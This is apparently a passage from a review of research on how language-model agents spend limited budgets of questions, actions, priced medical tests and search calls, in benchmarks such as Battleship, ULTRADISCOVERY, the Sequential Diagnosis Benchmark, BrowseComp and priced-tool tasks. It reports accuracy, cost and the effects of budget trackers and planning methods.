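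| with both and better timing | 0.764 | 21.0 | 15.0 | 0.490 | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 36.6 | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% |
| with better questions | 0.471 | 36.4 | 14.3 | 0.476 | 1.2% |
| with better shots | 0.727 | 22.4 | 12.0 | 0.348 | 6.2% |
| with both | 0.753 | 21.1 | 11.6 | 0.501 | 0.3% |
| with both and better timing | 0.782 | 20.1 | 15.0 | 0.513 | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% |
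| with better questions | 0.698 | 23.8 | 7.7 | 0.499 | 0% |
| with better shots | 0.708 | 23.3 | 8.0 | 0.474 | 0% |
| with both | 0.722 | 22.4 | 7.2 | 0.499 | 0% |

Better questions alone barely helped the two weaker models, Llama and GPT-4o. Llama gained nearly twice as much information per question and asked almost no redundant questions, but its F1 rose by only 0.026. GPT-4o's F1 rose by 0.021. Better shots alone raised F1 by 0.318 for Llama and 0.277 for GPT-4o.

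Multiplying the number of questions by the bits per question shows that, when the models played alone, Llama's questions provided about 3.6 bits a game and GPT-5's about 3.8. Yet Llama scored about half as much as GPT-5.

However, part of the gain from better shots comes from the revealed tiles and the ships' shapes, which the software also takes into account. The program that never asks questions scores 0.614 from those alone. Both weaker models did much worse than that program despite asking about 14 questions a game, so 0.614 is a better baseline for judging how much the answers help. With the software choosing the shots, Llama's own questions added 0.071 to that baseline and GPT-4o's added 0.113. Better questions raised those gains to 0.127 and 0.139, so they do help once the answers are used correctly.

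With all three replacements, Llama's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%, and its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0% to 67%. Captains played the same board separately, and the one that sank all the ships in fewer shots won. Llama's 54 games cost $1.44 with the replacements, while GPT-5's cost $143.83 without them.

Asking good questions can be a larger problem than using the answers, as a second game shows. In a version of *Guess Who?*, the player has to identify one of 100 characters after exactly eight yes/no questions. Better questions alone raised GPT-4o's success rate from 62% to 73%, while better use of the answers alone raised it to 67%. Both together raised it to 90%. The game has no shots to reveal information, so a player who asked nothing would have a 1% chance. Singling out one character in 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information, and eight perfectly reliable answers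 provide at most 8, which leaves little room for weak questions.

### Seven unused questions

Llama tended to ask all 15 questions at the start of the game. People and GPT-5 asked several early on, kept some for later and finished with about seven unused. Saving questions makes sense because shots may answer some of them, and a later question can focus on what the player still needs to know to choose the next shot, but there is no benefit in never using them.

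GPT-5 may have asked too few questions. When the software chose both questions and shots, the three models differed mainly in when they decided to ask. On average, GPT-5 asked 7.2 questions and scored 0.722, Llama asked 13.9 and scored 0.741, and GPT-4o asked 11.6 and scored 0.753. These differences are small for 54 games, but they suggest that asking more questions would have helped GPT-5. Grand and colleagues did not test the ask-or-shoot rule with GPT-5 because of the cost.

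The prompt may be partly responsible. It instructed captains to find the ships "as efficiently as possible" and showed how many questions and shots they had left, but it did not explain that questions carried no penalty. GPT-5 might have been saving questions on the mistaken assumption that they counted against it.

The ask-or-shoot rule made the weaker models ask more questions as well as spread them over the game. GPT-4o asked 15.0 questions with the rule and 11.6 without it, so better timing may not account for all of its improvement.

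Every game had the same cap, so the experiment can't show how captains would adapt to five questions or to 50. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) includes a small sweep of budgets, in which Claude Opus 5 chose which samples on a laboratory plate to measure. It typically reached the best one around its seventh measurement. When it had 28 measurements, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and reached the best one on its 21st. That was a single run, and the slow search did no harm because measurements within the cap carried no penalty. But the result suggests that a generous budget can make an agent less selective about what it checks first.

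### Limits of the Battleship results

The Bayesian software works because a programmer can use Battleship's simple, known rules to write code that generates every possible board. No such code exists for a company or a hospital patient. Training a model to imitate the software might remove the need for it at run time, but *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) found no comparable benefit on tasks outside the training.

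The ships also never move, so a correct answer stays correct and the captain has no reason to check anything again unless it doubts the spotter. Karim and Keon (2026) studied that kind of doubt in *Explore or Confirm?* by giving five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. Three models spent most of the budget re-testing candidates, while another relied too much on single readings in one set of problems. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, which suggests that the three models re-tested because they lacked ideas for what to test next, not because their measurements were limited.

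The models that played captain date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models now. The human baseline is also modest, since the players were ordinary people recruited online. Valerio Pepe, one of the game's designers, told MIT News in June 2026 that GPT-5 could beat an average player but that all the models still found experts hard to beat.

### ULTRADISCOVERY: investigating a world that keeps moving

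*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models in a world that changes while the agent investigates it. Automatic machinery runs 36 objects, such as feeders, printers and beacons, on five abandoned spacecraft. Near the end of each 24-tick cycle, most of the work stops, and then everything resets except the agent's notes and its record of events. The agent has to explain why the work stops and predict three instrument readings after an intervention it has never seen.

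Moving to another site, reading an instrument, waiting and maintaining an object each count as one action toward a limit of 200. Each takes at least one tick, and most instruments show only current or very recent values, so an agent that reads one instrument misses what the others show at that moment. The reset lets the agent return to the same point in a later cycle, and 200 actions cover about eight cycles if it doesn't use long waits.

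Several objects can share one hidden identity, although an introduction leads the agent to believe that every object works independently. Each identity performs only one act per tick, however many objects belong to it. Late in the cycle, scheduled maintenance merges the 36 objects into nine identities, which leaves most of the objects idle.

Maintenance earns no reward here and is useful only as an experiment, so the agent has to choose between one kind of check and another. In EnterpriseArena, the choice is between closing the books and raising money. Unused actions have no value, like unused questions in Battleship.

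Eleven models played 12 instances of the world in each of four versions. One version included a document describing the general form of the hidden law, one included transcripts that lined up readings from different places, one included both, and one included neither. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra also played four of the instances in each version, using their makers' own agent software.

No system predicted all three readings correctly within 200 actions. Li and colleagues divided the discovery of the hidden law into 18 findings. Without either aid, the eleven models collected the evidence for an average of 5.0 findings and stated the right conclusion for 2.9. Across all versions, Fable 5.1 averaged 7.6 findings and Astra 7.1, while the eleven models averaged 3.5 on the same instances.

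The cap is unlikely to be the main reason. A scripted route takes 39 actions to collect the readings needed for the prediction and submit it. The route's designers already knew the law, so an agent that didn't would need more actions, though nobody has calculated how many. But when Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the route's complete record in a single prompt, it still failed on all 30 instances in each version. Like Llama in Battleship, it had the information but could not turn it into the right prediction.

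More experiments didn't help much either. When the readings stayed at their separate sites, the document about the hidden law raised maintenance requests from 5.0 to 14.8 per run. Averaged over versions with and without transcripts, the document added only about one finding.

### Giving up the remaining budget

Before its last ten actions, an agent can skip ahead to them in one step, giving up the actions in between. The world keeps running during the skipped actions. Skipping cannot improve the agent's score, but many agents did it.

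In one run, Gemini 3.6 Flash took 22 readings, carried out no maintenance and concluded that work stopped because capacity fell below some threshold. It left 131 actions unused and never tested this idea. On the same instance, GPT-5.6 Sol requested ten experiments and corrected one of its mistakes before stopping after 146 actions. Both models got all three readings wrong.

The average run length indicates how often agents gave up their budget early. An agent that never does so needs at least 190 turns to reach the final ten actions. Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 65 turns, so it must have given up at least 125 actions per run on average. GPT-5.6 Terra (104), Gemini 3.1 Pro (111), GPT-5.6 Luna (129), GPT-5.6 Sol (140) and Claude Sonnet 5 (179) also averaged fewer than 190 turns, so each must have stopped early in at least some runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 252 turns, including retries, and made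 the most findings of the eleven. Longer runs did not guarantee more findings, since DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 276 turns but made fewer findings than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra gave up part of its action budget in one of its 16 runs, which shows how stopping early can hurt an agent's results. After 119 actions, it wrote down its current explanation and gave up 71 more. When it received the details of the final intervention, it called them "a critical exception" to that explanation in its notes. It had only ten actions left, used some of them for one more experiment on a neighbouring object, and got one of the three readings right.

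Li and colleagues also tried larger budgets on a single instance. With 600 actions, Fable 5.1 collected evidence for 11.2 findings on average, up from 8.8 with 200, and made one fully correct prediction in the version with both aids. Astra also kept finding new evidence after its 200th action, but ended with slightly less in total than in its shorter runs. Sol, which had 2,000 actions, found nothing new between action 168 and the final ten, and 92% of its actions were waits.

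## Medical diagnosis with priced tests

A Battleship captain can ask all 15 questions without penalty, but a doctor who orders every available test runs up a large bill. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark in which an agent or a human doctor must diagnose a patient while software adds up the price of the tests. It also introduces the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which makes a language model play a panel of doctors. The models tested are now out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still useful here because it ran the same agent with and without a budget.

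### From a published case to a bill

The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark contains 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. On each turn it can ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order tests by name, or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case. Another language model compares that diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

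Each visit to the doctor costs $300. To price a test, a language model translates the order into standard billing codes, and software looks them up in a large US health system's 2023 price list. Questions asked in a row count as one visit, which ends when the agent orders a test. An agent that asks three questions and then orders three tests pays for one visit, while an agent that alternates between questions and tests pays for three, spending $600 more for the same information.

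The basic rules don't cap the number of tests, and the cost of the tests doesn't count against the accuracy score. Nori and colleagues report accuracy and average cost separately.

### Results that nobody recorded

The agent gets its information from a gatekeeper, a language model (o4-mini) that has the whole case file, including the diagnosis. The gatekeeper reveals a finding only if the agent asks for it specifically, and refuses vague requests and requests for interpretation.

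In early trials, doctors and models often asked for tests that were not in the published case, and the gatekeeper at first replied that the result was not available. Because a published case mostly contains the tests that its doctors thought relevant, this reply revealed that the agent had departed from their approach. It also discouraged agents from trying other reasonable ways of reaching the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result consistent with the rest of the case, without telling the agent that it was invented.

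Invented results can decide a case, as in one published transcript about a woman with thickened tissue around her heart, kidneys and major blood vessels. The panel first suspected IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, and ordered an inexpensive blood test for it. The gatekeeper invented a normal result, so the panel moved Erdheim–Chester disease, a rare disorder of certain immune cells, to the top of its list. The panel noted which cells would prove that disease in a biopsy, then ordered one along with X-rays of the legs. The gatekeeper invented results for both tests that closely matched the disease.

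A real biopsy can miss the diseased tissue or come back unclear. A gatekeeper with access to the diagnosis may produce clearer results than a hospital would, which would make tests look more valuable than they are. Doctors who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis, but they were checking for leaks and premature disclosures, not for results that were too clear.

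In *EvoClinician* (2026), by contrast, the examination agent never invents results and replies that an unrecorded test is not available. The diagnosing agent still pays the test's listed price, or a fixed default price if it has none. Refusing to invent results keeps the evidence real but brings back the clue that Nori and colleagues wanted to remove. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) restricts the agent to a fixed set of evidence types, partly because free-form requests are harder for clinicians to audit. A fixed set also lets designers choose tests for which they have real results.

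### Accuracy and cost in 2025

Twenty-one doctors from the US and the UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, attempted the 56 most recent cases and made 764 diagnoses. They could order as many tests as they liked. The models attempted all 304 cases.

| Player | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (56 cases) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
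| o3 as a panel, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 as a panel, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several o3 panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models generally did somewhat better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the difference in samples doesn't explain the doctors' low score. Memorisation doesn't explain the models' high scores either, since most of the recent cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

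Among the unaided models, those that spent more tended to be more accurate. According to Nori and colleagues, weaker models considered fewer possible diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or excluded the right one. This explains their low spending better than good judgement about prices does.

In its prompt, o3 was instructed to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but prices were not mentioned. They therefore could not affect its choices, so its $7,850 bill doesn't show that it was bad at economising.

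### How the panel chooses tests

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles on a panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. The second chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between those diseases, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth suggests cheaper equivalents and rejects expensive tests that would reveal little, while the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. After debating, the panel asks questions, orders tests or gives a diagnosis.

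The ranked list of diagnoses roughly represents what the agent believes, and later research suggests that models need help producing it. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that Arya Rao and colleagues found models accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the possible ones. An agent that has thought of only one disease cannot choose a test to distinguish it from another.

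One of the benchmark's patients had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. Working alone, o3 suspected a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital, and it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported this, and the panel reached the right diagnosis for $795.

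The question was worth paying for even before the panel knew the answer. Suppose it needed its own $300 visit, a "yes" led to the $795 bill, and a "no" led to o3's $3,431 bill plus the extra $300. Asking first would then lower the expected bill if the chance of a "yes" were above about 10% (300/2,936). If a visit is already under way, the question adds nothing to the bill, so it is worth asking at any probability. This calculation counts only money, and the expensive route also missed the diagnosis.

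In the main runs, the panel could order three tests at once, which doctors considered more realistic because it spares patients repeated visits and waiting. Nori and colleagues also ran the panel on the 56 recent cases with one request at a time, so it saw each result before buying the next test. Accuracy was 83.9% either way, but the average bill fell from $5,084 to $3,991, presumably because early results made some later tests unnecessary. The human doctors also made one request at a time, which made their bills look better compared with the panel's in the main runs.

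### What the budget changed

The panel with a budget tracked its total spending against a maximum. It also saw an estimated price for each test before ordering and could cancel. The table shows one budget setting, which halved the average bill compared with the panel without a budget. This limit was clearly binding, unlike the cap on tool calls for most models in EnterpriseArena. Nori and colleagues found that accuracy fell further as they tightened the budget. However, the panel gained both a spending limit and price estimates, and the estimates alone might have saved money.

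At the setting in the table, the panel solved about 243 cases with the budget and 249 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. If the difference is real, each additional correct diagnosis cost about $117,000 in extra tests.

Whether that is worth paying depends on the harm a wrong diagnosis does, which the benchmark doesn't price. *GraphDx* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes that harm in the agent's goal, which is to minimise the cost of its tests plus a fixed penalty for a wrong diagnosis. By this measure, using the averages in the table, the panel with a budget is best if the penalty is below about $86,000, and the combined panels are best if it is higher. Each additional correct diagnosis costs less with the combined panels than with the single panel without a budget. That single panel is therefore not the best choice at any penalty, although it is more accurate and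 cheaper than o3 alone.

These results compare existing agents with each other. The best possible policy under these prices is unknown, because calculating it would require the probability of every finding under every disease. Nori and colleagues note that designers of diagnostic systems tried to collect such probabilities from experts decades ago, and that the difficulty kept those systems from being widely adopted.

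### Doctors without their books

The doctors could not use search engines, language models or other reference sources. In practice, they would look things up, consult colleagues and refer many of these patients to specialists. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, say the restriction allowed a fair comparison with raw human performance. The restriction was also practical, because doctors with a search engine could have found the published cases.

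A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested the effect of this restriction. According to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), general doctors were right in 22% of cases without aids and 36% with textbooks and internet search, while MAI-DxO was right in 83%. The reference material thus raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 percentage points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap.

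The comparison did not settle which doctors the AI should compete against. Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, and that the comparison included neither. In the 2025 paper, Nori and colleagues had argued that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of cases, and they left open whether AI should compete with individuals or with whole hospital teams. The doctors also had to work by text. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), researchers in a separate diagnosis study made a similar point about their own results, noting that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and nonverbal cues.

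Сизов attributes much of the improvement in the newer version to stronger underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 giving the best results, and some to the panel. This fits the 2025 results, in which the panel without a budget significantly raised accuracy for most models but not for o3 or o4-mini, which were already accurate. For those two, it significantly lowered costs.

### Nobody is healthy

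The journal chose its cases because they were hard and instructive, and every patient has a condition to diagnose. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives and did not know whether the panel's advantage would hold in everyday medicine.

The lack of healthy patients changes how useful each test is. Suppose a test detects 95% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 5% of people without it. If half the patients tested have the disease, a positive result is right 95% of the time. If only one in 100 has it, a positive result is right about 16% of the time, and most positives lead to further tests on healthy people. An agent that has learned to keep looking until it finds a rare disease would do well on the benchmark but could do badly in a general practice.

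The 2026 study used records of US emergency admissions, which are somewhat closer to ordinary patients than the journal's cases. 박 reports that MAI-DxO was right in 80% of these cases and doctors in 47%, a much smaller gap than on the journal's cases. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the panel's gains were limited in emergencies. Admitted patients are still a selected group, since the hospital has already judged them ill enough to stay.

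*SCOPE-AD* (2026) does include people without the disease. Its agent uses data from real participants in a long-running Alzheimer's study to classify each as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. It explicitly tracks the probability of each of these three ordered stages, and at every step either buys another test or commits to a diagnosis. It reached an average F1 of 77.7% across the stages while spending $50.46 per person. The task is much narrower than the journal's cases, with three possible answers instead of an open list, but it counts false alarms as errors.

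### Harm, delay and other price lists

A test's dollar price leaves out much of its burden on the patient. A biopsy can cause injury, and a slow result can be dangerous in an acute illness even if the test is cheap. Nori and colleagues list both problems, along with discomfort and local availability. They defend price as a rough proxy because invasive or scarce tests often cost more, and argue that applying the same prices to everyone still makes the comparison useful. That defence works best when agents order similar kinds of tests. If one agent prefers scans and another prefers biopsies, the agent that spends less could put the patient at greater risk.

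Tan and colleagues put harm into the choice of tests. Their software keeps a map of diseases, symptoms and tests, which language models build automatically, and ranks each test by

usefulness / (1 + cost × invasiveness)

Usefulness is an estimate of how well a test would distinguish between the leading diseases. If two tests have a cost level of 2 and invasiveness levels of 1 and 3, their denominators are 3 and 7, so the more invasive test has to be 2.3 times as useful to rank equally. Because the formula multiplies cost by invasiveness, a very cheap test gets almost no penalty for being invasive. The formula also can't determine when to stop testing, since some test always ranks first. A language model makes that decision after receiving the rankings.

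The comparison between the new system and MAI-DxO used 200 cases based on medical exam questions and 200 from real hospital records. On the exam cases, DeepSeek-V3 spent $1,062 per case alone, $2,460 with MAI-DxO, and $537 with the new system. On the hospital records, MAI-DxO spent $1,497 and the new system spent $340. MAI-DxO improved DeepSeek's accuracy on the exam cases but did badly with Llama 3.3 and on the hospital records.

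The models in the two studies ordered very different numbers of tests when working alone, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that the panel saves money. o3 ordered so many that the panel could remove thousands of dollars' worth. DeepSeek-V3 ordered far fewer, on easier cases, and a panel with a role for challenging every conclusion may have found more to test. Tan and colleagues were also testing MAI-DxO as a rival to their own system, so theirs is not a neutral evaluation.

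Dollar amounts from different benchmarks are not comparable. *MedAction* (2026) uses the US government's Medicare and Medicaid fee schedules, and a full work-up on 100 hard cases cost about $1,000 per case. Before specialised training, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters diagnosed 46% of cases correctly at an average of $841. After training for multi-turn diagnosis, it diagnosed 70% correctly at $1,011. The trained model spent less on its first turn ($264 against $352), and its total was still lower after four turns. Its average bill was higher only because it continued for longer (4.1 turns against 3.0). OpenAI's o3-mini took almost the same number of turns as the trained model, but spent $1,162 and diagnosed 62% correctly.

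## Web search agents with capped or priced tool calls

A web search agent has to answer a question without knowing which page holds the answer. Each search or page view is a check, and the final answer is the commitment. The budget in the medical study made a panel give up tests it would otherwise have ordered. Search agents, by contrast, often answer wrongly with most of their searches unused.

### Raising the cap

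Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave their agents two tools, each with its own cap. The search tool returns ten results per query, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract from the page). The browse tool opens a page. The agent's goal is to answer as many questions correctly as it can within the caps:

maximise the average over questions x of 1{ŷ(x) = y(x)}, subject to cᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for every tool i and question x

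Here ŷ(x) is the agent's answer, y(x) is the correct one, and 1{…} equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The agent makes cᵢ(x) calls to tool i, and bᵢ is the cap on those calls. As in Battleship, unused calls don't add to the score.

The agent's spending doesn't enter the objective. Liu and colleagues calculate it afterwards for each question:

C(x) = cost of tokens + Σᵢ cᵢ(x) × Pᵢ

Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Pᵢ is the price of a call, set at 0.1 cents for both tools.

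The main test was BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching. A standard Gemini 2.5 Pro agent averaged 13.77 searches per question with a cap of 30 and 14.24 with a cap of 100. The cap of 30 stopped it on 9% of questions, a cap of 50 on fewer than 1%, and the cap of 100 on none. With the cap of 100, the agent answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly, even though it left about 86 searches unused on average.

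Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, reached the cap of 30 much more often, on 43% of questions. Raising the cap to 100 let it make seven more searches per question, but its accuracy rose only from 9.0% to 10.0%.

### Showing the agent what is left

Liu and colleagues suspected that the agents stopped early because they did not know how much of their budget was left. Their Budget Tracker, which requires no training, adds a short block of text after every tool result showing how many searches and page views the agent has used and how many remain. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on BrowseComp with and without it.

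| Agent | Cap per tool | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2¢ |
| Standard | 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0¢ |
| Standard | 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9¢ |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8¢ |

With a cap of 10, the tracker raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, or about 32 questions. The agent with the tracker did as well as the standard agent with a cap of 100 and cost 31% less. It cost 31% more than the standard agent with a cap of 10, but only about 0.1 cents of the extra 1.6 cents went to additional calls, and the rest went to tokens.

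The tracker also raised accuracy when the cap was 100, by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine comparisons (three models on three sets of questions). Many of these gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, but since all nine are positive, it is unlikely that all of them are due to chance.

### Snippets and whole pages

With searches and page opens each capped at 10, the tracker increased searches by only 8% but page opens by 82%. The standard agent could have opened ten pages without giving up any searches, but it opened fewer than one on average. A snippet may show that a page mentions the right person without including the detail that would confirm the answer. The results suggest that the agent would often have done better to open a promising page than to write another query.

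They can't prove it, because the tracker may also have improved the queries. The standard agent with a cap of 100 opened more pages than the tracked agent with a cap of 10 but was no more accurate.

A more controlled experiment supports the same idea. *Programmatic Search Agents* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent whose search software retrieves pages and then selects passages for the agent to read. The agent never received 42.7% of the passages that supported the right answer and were available to the software. The researchers replayed runs up to a point where the software had returned no supporting passage, then replaced one passage with a useful one from the same page. This raised the success rate by 16.7 percentage points and reduced later searches by 64%. When the software had already returned some support, adding more produced no net gain. Some of the agent's later searches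 were therefore for information on pages the software had already retrieved.

### A counter that comes with advice

The tracker gives the agent more than a count. Its opening prompt also contains instructions on how to spend the budget:

| Budget remaining | Advised searches per step | Advised pages per step |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5 varied queries | up to 2–3 |
| 30–70% | 2–3 refined queries | 1–2 |
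| 10–30% | 1 focused query | at most 1 |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page view, only if essential | (same allowance) |

An agent that followed this advice with a cap of ten searches might make four in the first step, three in the second, and then one at a time. With a cap of 100, it would make at least 30 before leaving the first band. The advice alone would therefore make an agent search more when its cap is larger, and it also includes opening pages. Liu and colleagues did not test the counter without the advice, so their results can't show how much of the improvement comes from knowing the budget. *JET* (2026) adapts the same prompt for questions about code, again combining the counter with the advice.

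On 114 simulated customer-service tasks, the standard agent averaged 6.59 calls and succeeded 59.0% of the time, whether the cap was 30 or 50 calls. With the tracker and a cap of 50, it averaged 6.82 calls and succeeded 63.2% of the time. These averages are far below the cap, so if the gain is real, it probably came from something in the prompt other than a warning that calls were running out.

The other experiment used 500 programming tasks and a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. With a cap of 50 calls, the standard agent averaged 46 and solved 36.8% of the tasks. With the tracker, it solved 55.4% using almost the same number of calls. When the cap was 70, the gain shrank from 18.6 percentage points to 7.0. This would make sense if the standard agent was often cut off before finishing, while the agent with the tracker used the budget information to finish in time. Budget information probably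 helps most when the cap is tight.

### Testing an answer before accepting it

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling). It first has the agent sort a question's clues into exploration clues, which are broad enough to produce a list of candidates, and verification clues, which are narrow details for testing a candidate. If a question asks for a chemist born in the 1920s who dedicated a second book to a piano teacher, the agent would search for chemists of the right age and check dedications later. Searching for the dedication first might lead straight to the answer, but it could use up many searches without producing any candidates.

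The agent keeps a branching checklist of what it has tried, what failed and what each step cost. When it proposes an answer, a separate prompt has the model go through the question's clues and mark each one as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify so far. It then makes one of three decisions:

- It accepts the answer if every clue is satisfied.
- It continues if a few clues remain unverified, the approach looks sound and enough budget is left.
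- It changes direction if it finds a contradiction or a dead end, or if the remaining budget is too small to repair the current plan.

Before the next attempt, BATS replaces the full record with a summary of what the agent learned. Even after accepting an answer, it starts again with the remaining budget. At the end, a language model chooses among the accepted answers.

With each tool capped at 100 calls, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. It made 87.3 searches and opened 13.6 pages per question, using most of the search budget that the standard agent had left unused. It cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the standard agent, and only about 10 cents of that was for tool calls. These scores are now out of date, and even at the time OpenAI's Deep Research, which was trained for web search, scored 51.5%.

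Liu and colleagues tested each part's contribution using a version that stops at the first accepted answer. This version scored 18.7% on BrowseComp, falling to 17.0% without planning, 15.4% without verification, and 14.6% without either, the same as the tracker alone. Planning mattered more than verification on a Chinese counterpart with 289 questions, where the score fell from 39.1% to 34.6% without planning and to 37.7% without verification. On BrowseComp, continuing after the first accepted answer raised the score from 18.7% to the full system's 24.6%, which suggests that the verifier accepted many wrong answers.

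Liu and colleagues also had the standard agent answer each question repeatedly until its budget ran out, then took the most common answer. On a sample of 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate than this method at every budget they tried, so more searching does not fully explain its advantage.

### One budget for 500 questions

BrowseComp gives each question its own allowance, whereas *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave a model $10,000 to spend across 500 questions, with at most one search per question. Each question asked for a paragraph about a person, product or other named thing taken from real chat logs. The price of a search ranged from $0 to $10,000 across runs. Unspent money was worth nothing, so the price in effect capped the number of searches.

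One version of the prompt stated how many searches the model had left. The other gave the price per search, the total budget and the number of searches made so far, so the model had to calculate how many it had left. For example, if the budget is $10,000 and each search costs $50, a model that has made 60 searches has spent $3,000 and can afford 140 more. If it has answered only 100 of 500 questions, it also needs to search less often, because it has searched on 60% of the questions so far and can afford to search on only 35% of the remaining 400.

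Most models searched less as the price rose, but they overspent even when the prompt stated how many more searches they could afford. Among the six open-weight models, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 3 and another Qwen model often overspent even when searches cost more than $50, and Llama 3.2 and Mistral Small hardly responded to the price. When the models had to calculate the number of remaining searches themselves, none controlled its spending. The calculation takes only one subtraction and one division, so the models may have skipped it or ignored the result.

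The models were also poor at choosing which questions to search on. Wu, Lee and colleagues compared the models' choices with an ideal allocation that gives searches to the questions where they help most. This is a very demanding standard because it uses the actual results of searching and not searching on every question. A model that sees one question at a time can't know whether a later question will need the search more, so even the best policy would fall short.

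A search can also make an answer worse. Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B described "Sky Blue" as a colour and made no factual errors. After searching, it described two football clubs, and only 58% of its claims were correct. Searching lowered the score on 32% of 150 questions that the model had already answered very accurately without it. Some of these drops would occur by chance, since answers chosen for their high scores tend to score lower on a second attempt. Still, the example shows how search differs from the tiger game, where a free listen could never lower the best agent's expected reward because the agent could ignore it. A language model may be misled by what it finds.

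The models seem to have information about what they know that they don't use when deciding whether to search. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it needed help with a question. When they allowed searches on 40% of the questions and the classifier chose which ones, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for five of the six models and stayed level for the sixth. However, the comparison favours the classifier because it ranked all the questions before using any searches, while the models had to decide on each question in turn.

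### A market of priced tools

*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds prices to StableToolBench, a benchmark in which agents complete requests by calling online services. Each of the 765 tasks has a budget of 50 and about 20 relevant tools, each with a random price between 5 and 50. Because the prices differ, the agent has to decide which tool to use as well as whether to use one. An average tool costs 27.5, so the agent can afford only one call at that price. If it overspends, it earns nothing, however good its answer is.

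Their planning method, INTENT, checks every call before the agent makes it:

1. The agent proposes a call and explains what it hopes to learn.
2. A trained model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming that every call returns what the agent wanted.
3. For each call in the plan, a predictor estimates the probability ρ that it really would.
4. The software divides the call's price by ρ to allow for repeated attempts. A call with a 50% chance of working takes two attempts on average, so it counts at double its price.
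5. If the total, multiplied by a caution factor γ, fits the remaining budget, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the agent sees the projected costs and must propose something else.

Suppose an agent with 50 left in its budget plans a call that costs 12 and has an 80% chance of working, followed by one that costs 20 and has a 50% chance. The expected cost is 12/0.8 + 20/0.5 = 55, although the prices add up to 32. With γ = 1, the software rejects the plan, but γ = 0.9 lowers the total to 49.5 and the software accepts it.

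| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: tasks solved | Within budget | GPT-5 nano: tasks solved | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Prices and spending shown | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
| Tree search that drops plans over budget | 44.9% | 100% | 57.2% | 100% |
| BATS | 53.0% | 100% | 52.8% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

Seeing prices and spending helped both models, but GPT-4.1 mini still went over budget on a third of the tasks. The last three methods block any call that would break the budget, so part of their advantage is that the agent cannot be disqualified for overspending. GPT-4.1 mini solved about 46% of the tasks on which it stayed within budget on its own (30.9/67.2), much like the tree search. INTENT's further gain suggests that it improved the agent's plans as well as preventing overspending.

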